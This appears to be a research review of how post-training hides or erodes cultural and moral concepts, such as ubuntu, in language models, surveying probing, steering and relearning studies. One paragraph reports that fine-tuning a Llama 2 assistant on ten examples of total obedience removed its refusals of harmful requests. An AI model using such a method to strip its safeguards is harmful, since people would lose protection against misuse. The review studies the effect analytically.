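The explicit–implicit gap is the accuracy on English prompts that state the country minus the accuracy on local-language prompts that don't. The local-language prompts are closer to what a person in Dhaka would type. Across seven models from 2024 or earlier, the gap was usually above 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 points for Aya 8B in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap fell from 35 to 22 points between the Gemma 2 assistants with 9 billion and 27 billion weights, and from 37 to 20 points between the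 Llama 3.1 assistants with 8 billion and 70 billion.

Part of the gap reflects missing information rather than hidden knowledge. The smaller Gemma model chose the local city 43% of the time when no country was stated, and every time when one was. But "I live in Turkey" practically gives away the choice between Chicago and Istanbul. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions that gave no context, which is sensible when it can't know where the user lives. On an existing test of customs, which is closer to morality, the Gemma model's accuracy rose only from 75% to 86%.

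The gap also reflects a change of language as well as a change of context, so a model that reads Bengali poorly will have a large gap even if its default is not especially American. Veselovsky and colleagues found better evidence that the Gemma model had the knowledge by using a harder test, with five options from different cultures, so that it could not succeed merely by avoiding the American one. When they stated the country, its accuracy rose from 29% to 84% on Turkish questions and from 29% to 91% on Russian ones.

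A single word was often enough to change the answer. When the researchers put "biriyani", "Dhaka", "taka" or "rickshaw" before the question for Bangladesh, the gap shrank greatly across all the models and languages. If such a small cue changes the answer, the model must already have associated that answer with the country. Some of the cues came too close to giving the answer, though. One of the four words for Turkey was "Istanbul", which was also an answer to some of the city questions. A comparable cue for South Africa, such as "rand", would suggest the country but not any particular moral outlook.

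Naming the country also made the smaller Gemma model's open-ended writing less varied. The researchers sampled 30 responses to each of 24 prompts, such as a request for a story about a boy and his kite. When the prompt named the country, the average similarity between the model's responses rose from 0.337 to 0.368. GPT-4o's rose from 0.317 to 0.324, an increase about the size of the measurement error.

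They then had GPT-4o judge which responses were more stereotypical and which more faithful to the culture. On Turkish prompts, mentioning the country raised the smaller Gemma model's stereotype score from 0.003 to 0.222 and its faithfulness score from 0.083 to 0.267. Nobody from these cultures rated the responses. Altering the model's activations instead of the prompt produced fewer stereotypes in most of the languages.

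### Whether post-training creates the gap

Veselovsky and colleagues tested both the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which could in principle show whether post-training creates the gap. However, they discuss only the assistant's 37-point gap, and they gave the base model a different prompt with two worked examples. We can't infer from the assistant's gap that post-training caused it, because a base model trained mostly on English text might also favour American answers.

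In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) directly compared base models with the assistants trained from them. They wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age and the emergency phone number, and translated them into 12 languages. To measure American bias, they took the share of responses to non-English questions that included the US answer and subtracted the share expected by coincidence. Some local answers match the US one, such as the drinking age in Indonesia, which the paper gives as 21. Across 32 models, half the responses included the US answer, compared with an expected 26%.

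To compare base models with assistants, Mor-Lan and colleagues gave both the same three neutral examples, including a sum and a question about the largest ocean. In every model family, the assistant had a stronger American bias than its base model. They call this a "cultural alignment tax".

The assistants hadn't necessarily become worse at giving local answers, because they also listed more answers per question. The increase in the number of answers correlated at 0.95 with the increase in American bias. In the main test, where models saw only the question, 17.5% of responses added the US answer to a correct local one, while 6.5% replaced the local answer with it. A Korean who asks for her international phone code may get both +82 and +1. This looks more like a change in which answers the assistant includes than a deletion of the Korean code.

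Post-training also tended to reduce the imbalance between countries that share a language. Models as a group over-represented France and under-represented Haiti, Mali and Congo in their French answers. For questions in English, South Africa was among the under-represented countries. If the sister writes in English and doesn't say where she lives, the model may well answer as if she lived outside South Africa.

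Some models still defaulted to the American answer when Mor-Lan and colleagues named another country with a label such as "Locale: Mexico". Among models with more than 70% accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to give the US answer in a larger share of their errors. The researchers did not separate base models from assistants in this analysis, so it doesn't show whether post-training made the default harder to override. They also deliberately excluded moral norms, and an assistant that can list phone codes for two countries may still be unable to reason in two moral traditions.

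### Knowledge hidden by the language of the question

A model may fail because it has trouble with the language, even when the prompt names the country. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a model's command of a language from its access to local knowledge in *The Masked Advantage*. They asked roughly 80 models general and culture-specific multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. The culture-specific questions came from local sources and always named the country.

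Accuracy on the two sets isn't directly comparable, because one may be harder. They therefore estimated a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, using the formula

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Each additional point of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. A model has a separate ability for each combination of language and question type. The quantity of interest is then

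knowledge gap = (local − English ability on cultural questions) − (local − English ability on general questions)

On general questions, models always did worse in the local language than in English, by 0.79 on average, which would reduce a score of 70% in English to about 51%. Results on cultural questions were mixed. On average, models did better in Chinese by 0.48 but worse in Telugu and Nepali by 0.27. The knowledge gap was still positive in 98% of model-language combinations. In Telugu and Nepali, for example, models did worse by 1.22 on general questions but by only 0.27 on cultural ones, a knowledge gap of 0.95.

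Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can often recall local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that a weak command of the language hides this advantage. The best commercial models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had smaller language deficits and mostly did better on cultural questions in the local language.

Translation could also explain a positive knowledge gap. The general questions were translated from English, while the cultural questions were written in the local language and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translating a question in either direction makes it slightly harder, local-language scores would be lower on the general questions and English scores would be lower on the cultural ones. The gap would then be positive even if the model could access the same knowledge equally well in both languages. Native speakers checked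 the English translations, which makes this less likely, but the method still assumes that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty.

A researcher who tests ubuntu only in English might therefore underestimate what a model has retained. Testing in Zulu could have the same problem if the model's Zulu is poor. The design Zhang and colleagues used suggests asking in both languages and including other moral questions of similar difficulty as a control. None of their 13 languages is Bantu, so the size of either effect for ubuntu is unknown. Their questions also have fixed options, and they caution that access to knowledge may differ when a model writes its own answer.

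### Adapting to a perspective that the prompt supplies

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term capability elicitation for prompting a model to call up what it already knows. It uses in-context steerability for a model's ability to use new information in the prompt that should override its usual expectations, such as a person's answers to earlier survey questions.

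The researchers tested base models and assistants from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. Each prompt contained a task description and several examples, and the model had to predict the next output. Many tasks involved one person's opinions or preferences, and others involved draws from an unknown distribution of numbers. The researchers tried three prompt formats for each assistant and kept the best result.

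Assistants were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On standard ability tests run with the same procedure, assistants did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. So the assistants could still use examples to show what they knew, but were often worse at using them to adapt to someone else.

The task closest to moral framing used the World Values Survey, where models predicted a person's answers from her previous ones. Gemma's accuracy fell only slightly, from 42.1% for the base model to 40.4% for the assistant. But its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability of that answer fell from 22% to less than 2%. The assistant chose the right answer almost as often, but when it chose wrongly, it often gave the right answer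 almost no probability. Llama's loss rose much less, from 1.57 to 1.76, so the effect varies considerably between models.

Suppose the sister describes three family quarrels that her grandmother settled by first bringing the two sides together, then asks what her grandmother would say about the debt. If the base model follows the grandmother's pattern but the assistant still recommends clear boundaries, post-training has made the model less steerable. But the assistant might answer well when a prompt names ubuntu, because it already has that concept.

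Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create expectations too strong for a few examples to override, or may train models too heavily on tasks with one right answer. They left testing these explanations to later work. Training experiments could show whether one-sided examples reduce steerability in the same way.

They showed that fine-tuning need not have this effect. Their method trains a base model on tasks that each have many valid outputs. A training sequence usually begins with a description, followed by several outputs in random order. The model has to allow for everything that fits the description when it predicts the first output, and it can also use the earlier outputs when it predicts each later one. On multiple-choice tasks from sources excluded from training, the resulting models matched the base model's accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, improved on it in 3 and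 did worse in 2. Because the training started from base models rather than assistants, these results are evidence that developers can preserve steerability, but not that they can restore it.

### A ladder of prompts for ubuntu

A researcher could test for ubuntu by adding different information to the sister's question about the debt and giving each version to both the base model and the assistant.

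| Addition to the question | What a faithful ubuntu answer would show | What the prompt supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The model uses ubuntu by default | The dilemma alone |
| "We live in Soweto." | The model connects ubuntu with a place where people use it | A cue that can also invite stereotypes |
| "In our family, a quarrel makes both people less than they were." | The model can reason from the idea | Part of the concept's content |
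| "Answer in terms of ubuntu." | The model can supply the content when given the name | The name alone |
| The name and a paragraph explaining it | The model can apply an explanation | The name and most of the content |

If the assistant doesn't mention ubuntu when the prompt names Soweto, it hasn't necessarily failed. People in Soweto hold many moral views, and the sister may want practical advice about money. Responses to this prompt are more informative when compared with responses to the Leeds version. If the base model mentions ubuntu often for Soweto but seldom for Leeds, and the assistant mentions it about equally often for both, post-training has weakened the connection between the concept and the place.

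If the prompt describes the idea, the model may just repeat that description. Better evidence would be a conclusion that the prompt doesn't state, such as that the brother has a duty to come back to family gatherings even if he can't repay the money. The researcher could also describe the outlook and ask what it is called, since a model that replies "ubuntu" must have learned the connection in training.

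If the model fails when given only the name, the researcher should try *utu* and *umunthu*, and then the description, before concluding that the concept is missing.

Without a control, an assistant's success in applying a concept after reading a full definition is weak evidence that it retained the concept. One possible control is an invented moral concept with a made-up name, explained at the same length. For example, the concept could be that a debt between relatives lapses unless both of them reaffirm it aloud every year. If the assistant applies this concept as well as it applies ubuntu, the definition was probably enough in both cases.

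The evidence for deletion would be clearest if an assistant failed with every name for ubuntu while its base model succeeded, and if the assistant handled ubuntu's definition no better than it handled the invented concept.

### Reciting, stereotyping and applying

An answer can use the word "ubuntu" without applying the concept. An assistant might recite the definition "a person is a person through other persons" and then give its usual advice about finances and boundaries. Or it might tell the sister that in African families money belongs to everyone, so she must forgive her brother out of respect for the elders. This stereotype misrepresents ubuntu because it leaves out what the brother owes her.

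An answer that applies ubuntu might recommend that the brother acknowledge the debt before the family and that the sister give him a way to repay it without shame. She might reasonably forgive the debt or insist on repayment, so researchers shouldn't score the answer by which one it recommends.

*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that what a model knows doesn't always match what it does. It sorts responses from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B by whether the model recognises a cultural taboo and whether its behaviour respects that taboo. The models sometimes recognise a taboo but fail to act on it, and sometimes avoid breaking one they don't recognise, so a suitable response can be accidental. However, a taboo is usually a rule against a particular act, which is easier to follow than a view about what makes someone a person.

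Researchers could test whether a model is applying ubuntu or repeating a stereotype of it by changing one detail of the sister's story at a time. If the brother had gambled the money away and lied about the shop, an answer based on ubuntu should include more for him to do before the two can be reconciled. If the siblings lived in Leeds instead of Soweto, the reasoning should stay much the same. A model repeating a stereotype would be more likely to drop the proverb when the family lives in Leeds and to give the same advice whether or not the brother lied.

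## Training experiments that induce the loss and reverse it

Assistants differ from their base models in many ways at once, so comparing the two can't show which part of post-training makes a model harder to steer. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of a disagreement about values. The models soon stopped choosing the other side even when told to, but brief training of a different kind restored their ability to do so. The first training had therefore probably made the opposing value inaccessible without deleting it, although the experiment lacks a control to rule out the possibility that the models quickly relearned it.

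### One-sided training on everyday decisions

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two possible actions each. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. They cover six dimensions on which the psychologist Geert Hofstede compared national cultures: attitudes to hierarchy, individualism, uncertainty, achievement, the long term and indulgence. Each dimension has two opposing poles. One question about uncertainty is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

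Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model towards each pole, making twelve copies per model. They trained each copy on between 219 and 254 questions, three times over and with the two actions in both orders. They reserved for testing every question about work and family, and a third of the questions on other topics.

They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on the Llama model. In SFT, the target was always the action from the chosen pole. For DPO and RLHF, they simulated judges who always preferred that action, and in some RLHF runs they reversed 25% or 45% of the preferences. OpenAI offers GPT-4.1 mini only as a finished assistant, so at least one of the three models had already been post-trained. The experiment therefore measures the effect of additional one-sided training rather than the full change from base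 model to assistant.

The default test gives the model a question without any perspective. The steering test adds a description of one pole, such as prioritising individual autonomy and personal choice, and instructs the model to follow it without exception. The recognition test uses almost the same prompt but asks which action fits the description. A question counts as steerable or recognised only if the model answers correctly for both poles. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time, and always picking the same action would never pass.

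### How the other side disappeared

Before training, the Llama model recognised both sides of 76% of the test questions and could be steered on 88%. After SFT, it chose the trained side by default on practically all of them, recognised both sides of 11% and could be steered on 0.9%. The results for work and family were within about two percentage points of these, so the preference spread to topics that SFT had not covered.

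The researchers also removed the two actions and had the model answer in its own words. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated the answers from 1 to 7. In the default column below, 4 is balanced and 7 is entirely on the trained side. In the next column, 7 means the answer fully takes the opposing side, as instructed. The values are averages over the twelve Llama copies, which makes the starting default exactly 4.

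| Training updates | Default, own words | Told to take the opposing side, own words | Steerable, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 6.28 | 88% |
| 48 | 5.54 | 5.94 | 27% |
| 1,314 | 6.11 | 4.89 | 0.7% |
| End of training | 6.09 | 5.12 | 0.9% |

After 1,314 updates, the model picked the trained action on almost every multiple-choice question, whatever the instruction. Its free-form answers still leaned towards the side it had been told to take, so a multiple-choice test alone would have made the loss look nearly complete. The loss appeared later in GPT-4.1 mini, which, in samples of 75 free-form answers, was good at following instructions to take the opposing side until the last two checkpoints.

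The DPO results show most clearly that a model can stop using the concepts by default and still be steered to use them. With a strong penalty for moving away from the original model (a β of 2), default use collapsed almost completely, while steerability and recognition stayed above 80%. With a weaker penalty (a β of 0.05), default use fell about as far, but steerability and recognition also fell, both to below 25%.

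The results of RLHF changed little when a quarter of the preferences favoured the opposing side. The reward models still scored the majority's action higher on nearly every question, and under the weakest penalty the default reached 93%, about the same as with unanimous judges. When 45% dissented, it reached 70%.

Other RLHF results suggest one-sided preferences were not the only cause of the lost steerability. At a β of 0.1, the trained side made up only 57% of default choices, so the default had barely moved. But the average rating for following instructions in free-form answers fell from 6.28 to 4.31, below the 5.38 at a β of 0.001, where the default had collapsed. GPT-5.6-Luna also marked 31% of the free-form answers at a β of 0.1 as malformed.

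Some of the loss is probably general damage to the model. The KL penalty in these runs covered only the choice between the two listed actions, so it did little to protect the model's other behaviour. Training for the same length of time on evenly mixed answers would help show how much of the loss comes from favouring one side.

### Whether the models could not or would not comply

Dierking and colleagues found that in most steering failures the model also failed the recognition test, which makes them "can't" rather than "won't" failures. For the fully trained Llama model, the averages imply that about nine in ten failures were "can't" failures.

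But "can't" is stronger than the evidence supports. A model that had lost the opposing value and guessed would recognise about 25% of the questions, and Llama recognised only 11%. A model that ignored the description and picked the trained action 87% of the time would also score about 11%, since 0.87 × 0.13 is about 0.11. A habit of picking the trained action would therefore explain the result without any loss of understanding.

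The prompt also supplies much of what the model needs. A model needs little prior knowledge of individualism to recognise that assessing students on their own performance fits a principle of individual autonomy. If it still fails, it has more likely stopped using the description in the prompt than forgotten the value. Goyal and colleagues, whom Dierking and colleagues cite, found something similar. During instruction fine-tuning, models relied first more and then less on prompt information that contradicted memorised facts.

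Given this and the free-form answers, most of the collapse is most likely a failure of readout. Recognition and steering are also less tightly linked than the "can't" label implies. Before any one-sided training, the Llama model could be steered on more questions than it recognised, so steering sometimes worked without recognition.

### Bringing the other side back

The researchers then trained the twelve collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions, split evenly between the two poles. After a few updates, recognition and steerability had both risen above 90% on the test questions. They ended at 94% and 95%, higher than before the one-sided training, but the models still chose the trained side by default 90% of the time.

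The recovery extended to work, family and free-form answers. The model scored 6.63 when told to take a side in its own words, compared with 6.28 originally. But the model trained towards short-term thinking largely lost its trained default, which fell to 35%. Only 21% of the free-form answers from the model trained towards care and cooperation were valid.

The models may have retained the opposing value and regained access to it through the recognition questions. Or they may have quickly learned the simple task of reading a description and picking the action that resembles it. Always choosing the same side no longer worked, because both sides were correct equally often. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may have carried over directly to the other.

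A second experiment gives the relearning explanation some support. It used survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. The starting model recognised both sides of 13% of the political questions, although it could be steered on 46%. One-sided training raised recognition to 33% but lowered steerability to 31%. Recognition training then raised recognition to 64% and steerability to 66%. Both figures ended well above their starting levels, so recognition training must have improved the models' performance at the task as well as undoing any damage.

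To separate the explanations, researchers would need to give the same recognition training to a model that never had the concept, which is the usual control for relearning. Every ordinary language model has the concept of individualism, but researchers could instead use an invented principle, such as the rule about reaffirming a family debt every year.

Another useful test would be to train recognition on five of the six dimensions and measure steerability on the sixth. If a model regained collectivism after practising only with questions about hierarchy, travel plans and the like, the practice could not have retaught it, so the recovery would have to come from the model's existing knowledge and the description in the prompt.

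### What relearning speed can show

Psychologists have long used faster relearning, called "savings", as a sign that a person retains something they can't recall. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace the idea that stored memories can be inaccessible to Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885. They also cite work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, first released in 2023, in which a different prompt restored abilities that language models seemed to have lost in fine-tuning.

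In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small models on simple children's stories, some of which had a plot twist, and then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. They also pretrained another model on stories without twists, the kind of control that the CDEval experiment lacks. Finally, they trained all the models to write twists and used a classifier to check the results.

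The table shows the share of stories with a twist. Its results come from the only one of three removal methods that reduced this share to the comparison model's level.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

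The models that had once written twists relearned them faster, which is good evidence that fine-tuning had not completely erased what they had learned. But the comparison model had caught up by 3,000 steps. A researcher who checked only then would have found no difference, and one without a comparison model might have mistaken new learning, like that model's rise to 81%, for recovery. The estimates are also noisy. With one of the other removal methods, the share fell from 88% at 30 steps to 50% at 300.

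Jain and colleagues explain these results with what they call a wrapper, a small change that alters how a model uses an ability but leaves the ability in place. In another experiment, they pretrained a model to count the letter *a* in a string and fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*. Some of the fine-tuning strings had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer for them by counting *a* and adding one. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons improved its counting of *a* again.

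However, the ability hidden by the wrapper was very common in pretraining, where counting *a* made up between 50% and 99.9% of the counting examples. The researchers varied how rare the new skill was, but did not test whether a rare old skill would survive in the same way.

Other work supports the link between prior knowledge and learning speed. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that speech models relearned a forgotten language faster than comparison models did. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned the codes for medical terms sooner if it had some latent knowledge of them. It stopped improving on those terms by its tenth pass through the data but kept acquiring the others up to the twentieth. Because the model eventually learned terms it had not known, success after enough training is little evidence of what a model knew beforehand.

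Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To distinguish retention from relearning, the researchers retrained the model on questions about half of the old material and tested it on the other half.

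Accuracy on the untouched half returned to nearly 100% early in the new task and was still 96% at the end. The retraining questions didn't contain those answers, so the model must have retained them. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, meaning that the model had lost the ability to apply its knowledge to the task but not the knowledge itself.

They also report a result closer to morality. Training a Llama 2 assistant on ten examples that recast it as completely obedient cut its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals raised the rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of retention than the biography experiment, because refusing is simple enough to learn from scratch with a few examples.

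In the CDEval result, keeping some questions about collectivism back for testing doesn't prevent the model from relearning the value from the others, because they all involve it. The biographies avoid this problem, since knowing one invented person's birthday doesn't help a model work out another's.

### Hidden knowledge that later erodes

Knowledge that fine-tuning has only hidden may still disappear if training continues. Palit and colleagues tracked this process in models trained on two sets of invented biographies, A and B. Details such as home towns and employers came from one half of a list for A and from the other half for B. They then fine-tuned the models on new people whose details all came from B's half.

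Recall of A quickly collapsed. It partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. The explanation starts from the fact that questions about home towns all look alike, so the model represents them in similar ways. Early in fine-tuning, nearly every new example pushes the model towards B's half of the answers, and the push carries over to the old facts as well:

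speed at which an old fact's representation moves ≈ α × average push from the new facts

α is the share of structure that all the questions have in common, from 0 to 1. The old representations move together, so the differences between them, which carry the individual facts, mostly remain. In a simplified version of the model, when accuracy on A was lowest, the right answer to most facts in A still ranked first within its own half of the answer list. The model got these facts wrong because it now ranked answers from the other half higher.

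The recovery depends on normalization, a step that rescales each representation to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once getting the new facts right depends on that part, training reverses the shift and the old facts become accessible again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact keep building up and cause lasting forgetting.

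Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in the pretrained language model OLMo 2 1B. When they fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly assigned answers, its recall of old facts recovered and then eroded. Recall never recovered when they used real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer, because the common shift kept helping with the new facts. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in this case too, so training had mostly hidden them.

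Ordinary post-training may be more like the products. If most of the example answers about family quarrels discuss boundaries and honest conversation, a shift towards that framing remains useful. The model could then retain ubuntu without expressing it, however long training lasted. This is only an analogy, since a framing is more complex than a fact and the researchers studied a single pretrained model.

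*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the hidden ability did deteriorate. Researchers trained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Early in this fine-tuning, the model stopped performing well in French but recovered immediately when French returned to the training data. After about 100 steps, its internal representations of French began to lose their distinctions, and it then relearned French much less well. The researchers saw a similar pattern with English and Turkish.

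The number of steps can't be applied to other models, because step size and training data differ. Zheng and colleagues, for example, found that 96% of the old answers were still recoverable at the end of a whole new task. But both results make it risky to infer from a short experiment that a concept will survive the much longer post-training of a commercial assistant. Researchers would need to test recovery from several checkpoints.

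### Restoring a perspective to the default

Recognition training makes the opposing side available on request, but it doesn't help a user who doesn't think to ask. Dierking and colleagues therefore also propose stance-distribution matching, which controls the default. The developer decides how often each perspective should appear, and training penalises departures from that target while optimising for reward.

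If the weight of this new penalty is w, then as the ordinary KL penalty becomes very weak, the odds between two perspectives approach

target odds × exp(−deficit / w)

The deficit is the difference between the highest rewards available within each perspective. Suppose a developer wants 10% of answers to use ubuntu, and every ubuntu answer has a reward 0.1 lower than the alternatives. With a w of 1, about 9% of answers still use ubuntu. With only the ordinary penalty and a β of 0.01, ubuntu's share would fall from 10% to about 0.0005%.

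In a preliminary test, the researchers rewarded a model for favouring achievement while asking for a spread of views on hierarchy. The default probability of the achievement side rose from 43% to 97%. The mix of views on hierarchy moved closer to the target, and the KL divergence between them fell from 0.58 to 0.24. A second run, which rewarded indulgence and set a target for individualism, improved less.

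To use the method, someone must name the perspective in advance, and a judge must be able to identify it in an answer. An existing language model may be able to judge collectivism. If a concept is recorded in only a few pages, the judge might miss good examples or reward stereotypes. Dierking and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether the method preserves both steerability and the model's default use of the perspective.

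### From common values to a rare concept

A concept such as ubuntu may have a weaker representation than the common values in CDEval, and the same training would then damage it more. CDEval also scores only the chosen action, so a model could count as collectivist for putting the family first even if its reason is that good relations are useful to the individual.

In another respect, the experiment is harsher than ordinary post-training. SFT showed each Llama copy the opposing action more than 1,300 times, always as the wrong answer. An assistant's training data probably rarely mention ubuntu. Deployed models also learn from many signals at once, including instruction-following examples, which could preserve the steerability that one-sided training removed. The results could therefore overstate how much post-training suppresses a perspective, or understate how easily a rare one is lost.

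A direct test would combine the CDEval measures with the comparison model that Jain and colleagues used. Researchers could pretrain three small models on the same text, adding many documents about ubuntu for one, a few for another and none for the third, then give all three the same post-training. They could then train each model on the same handful of ubuntu examples and test it at several points on new cases, such as the brother's debt. If the model that saw a few documents learned no faster than the one that saw none, they would need to test the copy of it saved before post-training. If that copy learned faster, post-training would be the likely cause of the loss.

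## What probes and feature analyses find inside the model

An assistant that fails every question about ubuntu may still represent the concept internally, and researchers can look for it in the model's activations. Studies of broader moral and political content have found that post-training makes some distinctions sharper and others fainter, but they found little sign that it removes them. Another study found that a model can represent the right answer to a question and still systematically favour the wrong one. None of these studies looked for a concept as rare as ubuntu.

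### Probes, features and activation steering

A language model processes a prompt in a few dozen layers. At every token, each layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers use a probe to find a direction in this space that separates two kinds of text. They might give the model 200 replies, half of which express ubuntu, find the direction that best separates the halves, and then test whether it also separates new replies.

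A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. The entries are directions, called features. Researchers can train an SAE without choosing a concept first, then interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Neither probes nor feature analyses show that the model uses what it represents. Researchers test this with activation steering, in which they add a direction to the activations while the model is answering and check whether the answer changes. This is different from steerability, which concerns instructions in the prompt.

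### Five moral foundations before and after post-training

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These come from moral foundations theory, which holds that morality involves several distinct concerns, not just harm. They compared the base and post-trained versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

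For each moral foundation, the researchers collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios, most of them written by GPT-5 mini and checked by human experts. In each layer, they averaged the model's activations for these scenarios and subtracted the average for a contrasting set, such as breaches of ordinary social norms, to get a direction for that foundation. They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and measured how far each post's activations lay along the direction.

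Yu and colleagues measured separation as the average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, divided by the typical spread within a group. All 35 combinations of base model and foundation showed significant separation, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a post that expresses the foundation would score above a comparison post about 55% to 69% of the time, where 50% is chance. The base models therefore contained information about all five foundations, but a single direction separated real posts only weakly. These distances are also somewhat inflated, because each comes from the layer with the largest distance for that combination.

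The effect of post-training varied by model family. The distance for care rose by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B, and the distance for sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral 7B. In the largest Llama model, no foundation's distance changed by more than 0.14. All five distances fell in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.09 to 0.34, while those in the larger Qwen models changed less and mostly fell. The Qwen2.5-7B base model had the highest average distance in the study, at 0.59. A foundation starting at that average would still have a distance of about 0.25 after the largest drop, close to the median for loyalty across the base models.

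These declines may overstate the damage, because Yu and colleagues compared both versions at the layer where the base model did best, and the post-trained model might have done better at another layer. But they found a similar pattern with activation steering, for which they chose the best layer separately for each model. They added each foundation's direction to the activations while the models filled in a moral questionnaire with a five-point scale. Adding a direction 10% as large as the activations raised the score for that foundation by about 0.04 points in the Llama 3.1 8B base model and 0.14 points in the post-trained version. For Mistral, the increases were 0.01 and 0.26. In all four Qwen models, the effect was two to four times as large before post-training as after it.

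Post-training can strengthen or weaken the link between a moral distinction and a model's answers, perhaps depending on the developer's method. Part of the increase in Llama and Mistral could come from assistants being better at filling in questionnaires.

The posts' vocabulary could explain part of the separation. The scenarios had similar lengths, and the moral ones were not uniformly more negative than the social-norm ones. But posts about authority may mention bosses, parents and the police, and a direction that responded to those words would separate the posts without representing authority as a moral concern. Steering activations along the directions also shifted answers about political ideology in ways psychologists would expect from the theory, which is some evidence against this explanation.

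Using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Yu and colleagues found that the care direction in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B broke down into narrower features, including some for physical suffering and others for emotional distress. The features aligned most strongly with fairness and loyalty in the base version, and with care and sanctity in the post-trained version. The two versions had different types of SAE, which could account for some of the difference.

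Ubuntu would be harder to find than any of the five. The question about the brother's debt involves care for a relative, family loyalty and fair repayment, and a model could represent all three without representing the idea that persons become persons through others. An ubuntu probe would have to distinguish replies that express this idea from replies that express only loyalty.

### Partisan language in Llama 3.1 8B

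*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares a model's activations with the text it wrote about US party politics. Tam used a direction from an earlier probe that separated Republicans from Democrats in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B. That probe was trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, and it ranked a Republican tweet above a Democratic one about 94% of the time.

Tam gave the base and post-trained models 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and measured their activations along this direction. The scores spanned 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the post-trained model, more than a fourfold narrowing. The models' continuations changed in a similar way. Given an opening about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the base model continued in the organisation's own voice, while the post-trained model described the organisation and listed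 its positions.

Tam also trained an SAE on the tweets and picked out five features that responded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. These features activated occasionally in the base model but never activated in the post-trained model on any of the 84 openings. Across the openings, 244 features activated in the post-trained model, compared with 706 in the base model.

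Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure intact but disconnected it from the model's output. The probe's success on tweets is good evidence that the post-trained model can still distinguish the parties. But the probe's direction came from the post-trained model, and Tam cautions against using it to measure partisanship in the base model. Without a probe trained on the base model, we can't tell how much of the original structure survived.

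The narrowing is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't specify whether the post-trained model received the openings in its chat format. If it did, the activations may have come from formatting tokens that were the same for every opening, which would have made the scores more alike whatever the subject. The silent policy features are also less striking than they sound, because even in the base model one of them responded to only six openings, three of them about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

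There is better evidence that post-training weakened the representations' connection to the output. When Tam added the feature for attacks on Biden, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the post-trained model went on describing their aims. Tam also found that adding a feature moved the partisan score equally in both models. Adding a fixed direction to any model's activations moves the score by the same amount, as a matter of arithmetic, so this result isn't evidence of what survived post-training, although Tam takes it as a sign that the representations still respond. The connection can't be completely cut, since in the earlier work adding the whole partisan direction to the post-trained model sometimes reversed its stance.

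If ubuntu behaved like partisanship in this model, it would be a case of default suppression. But a model has far more opportunity to learn about American party politics than about ubuntu, because American party politics is among the best-documented subjects in English.

### Information that a model represents but misreads

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested probes and model answers on the same questions, using six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. The texts were students' chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts.

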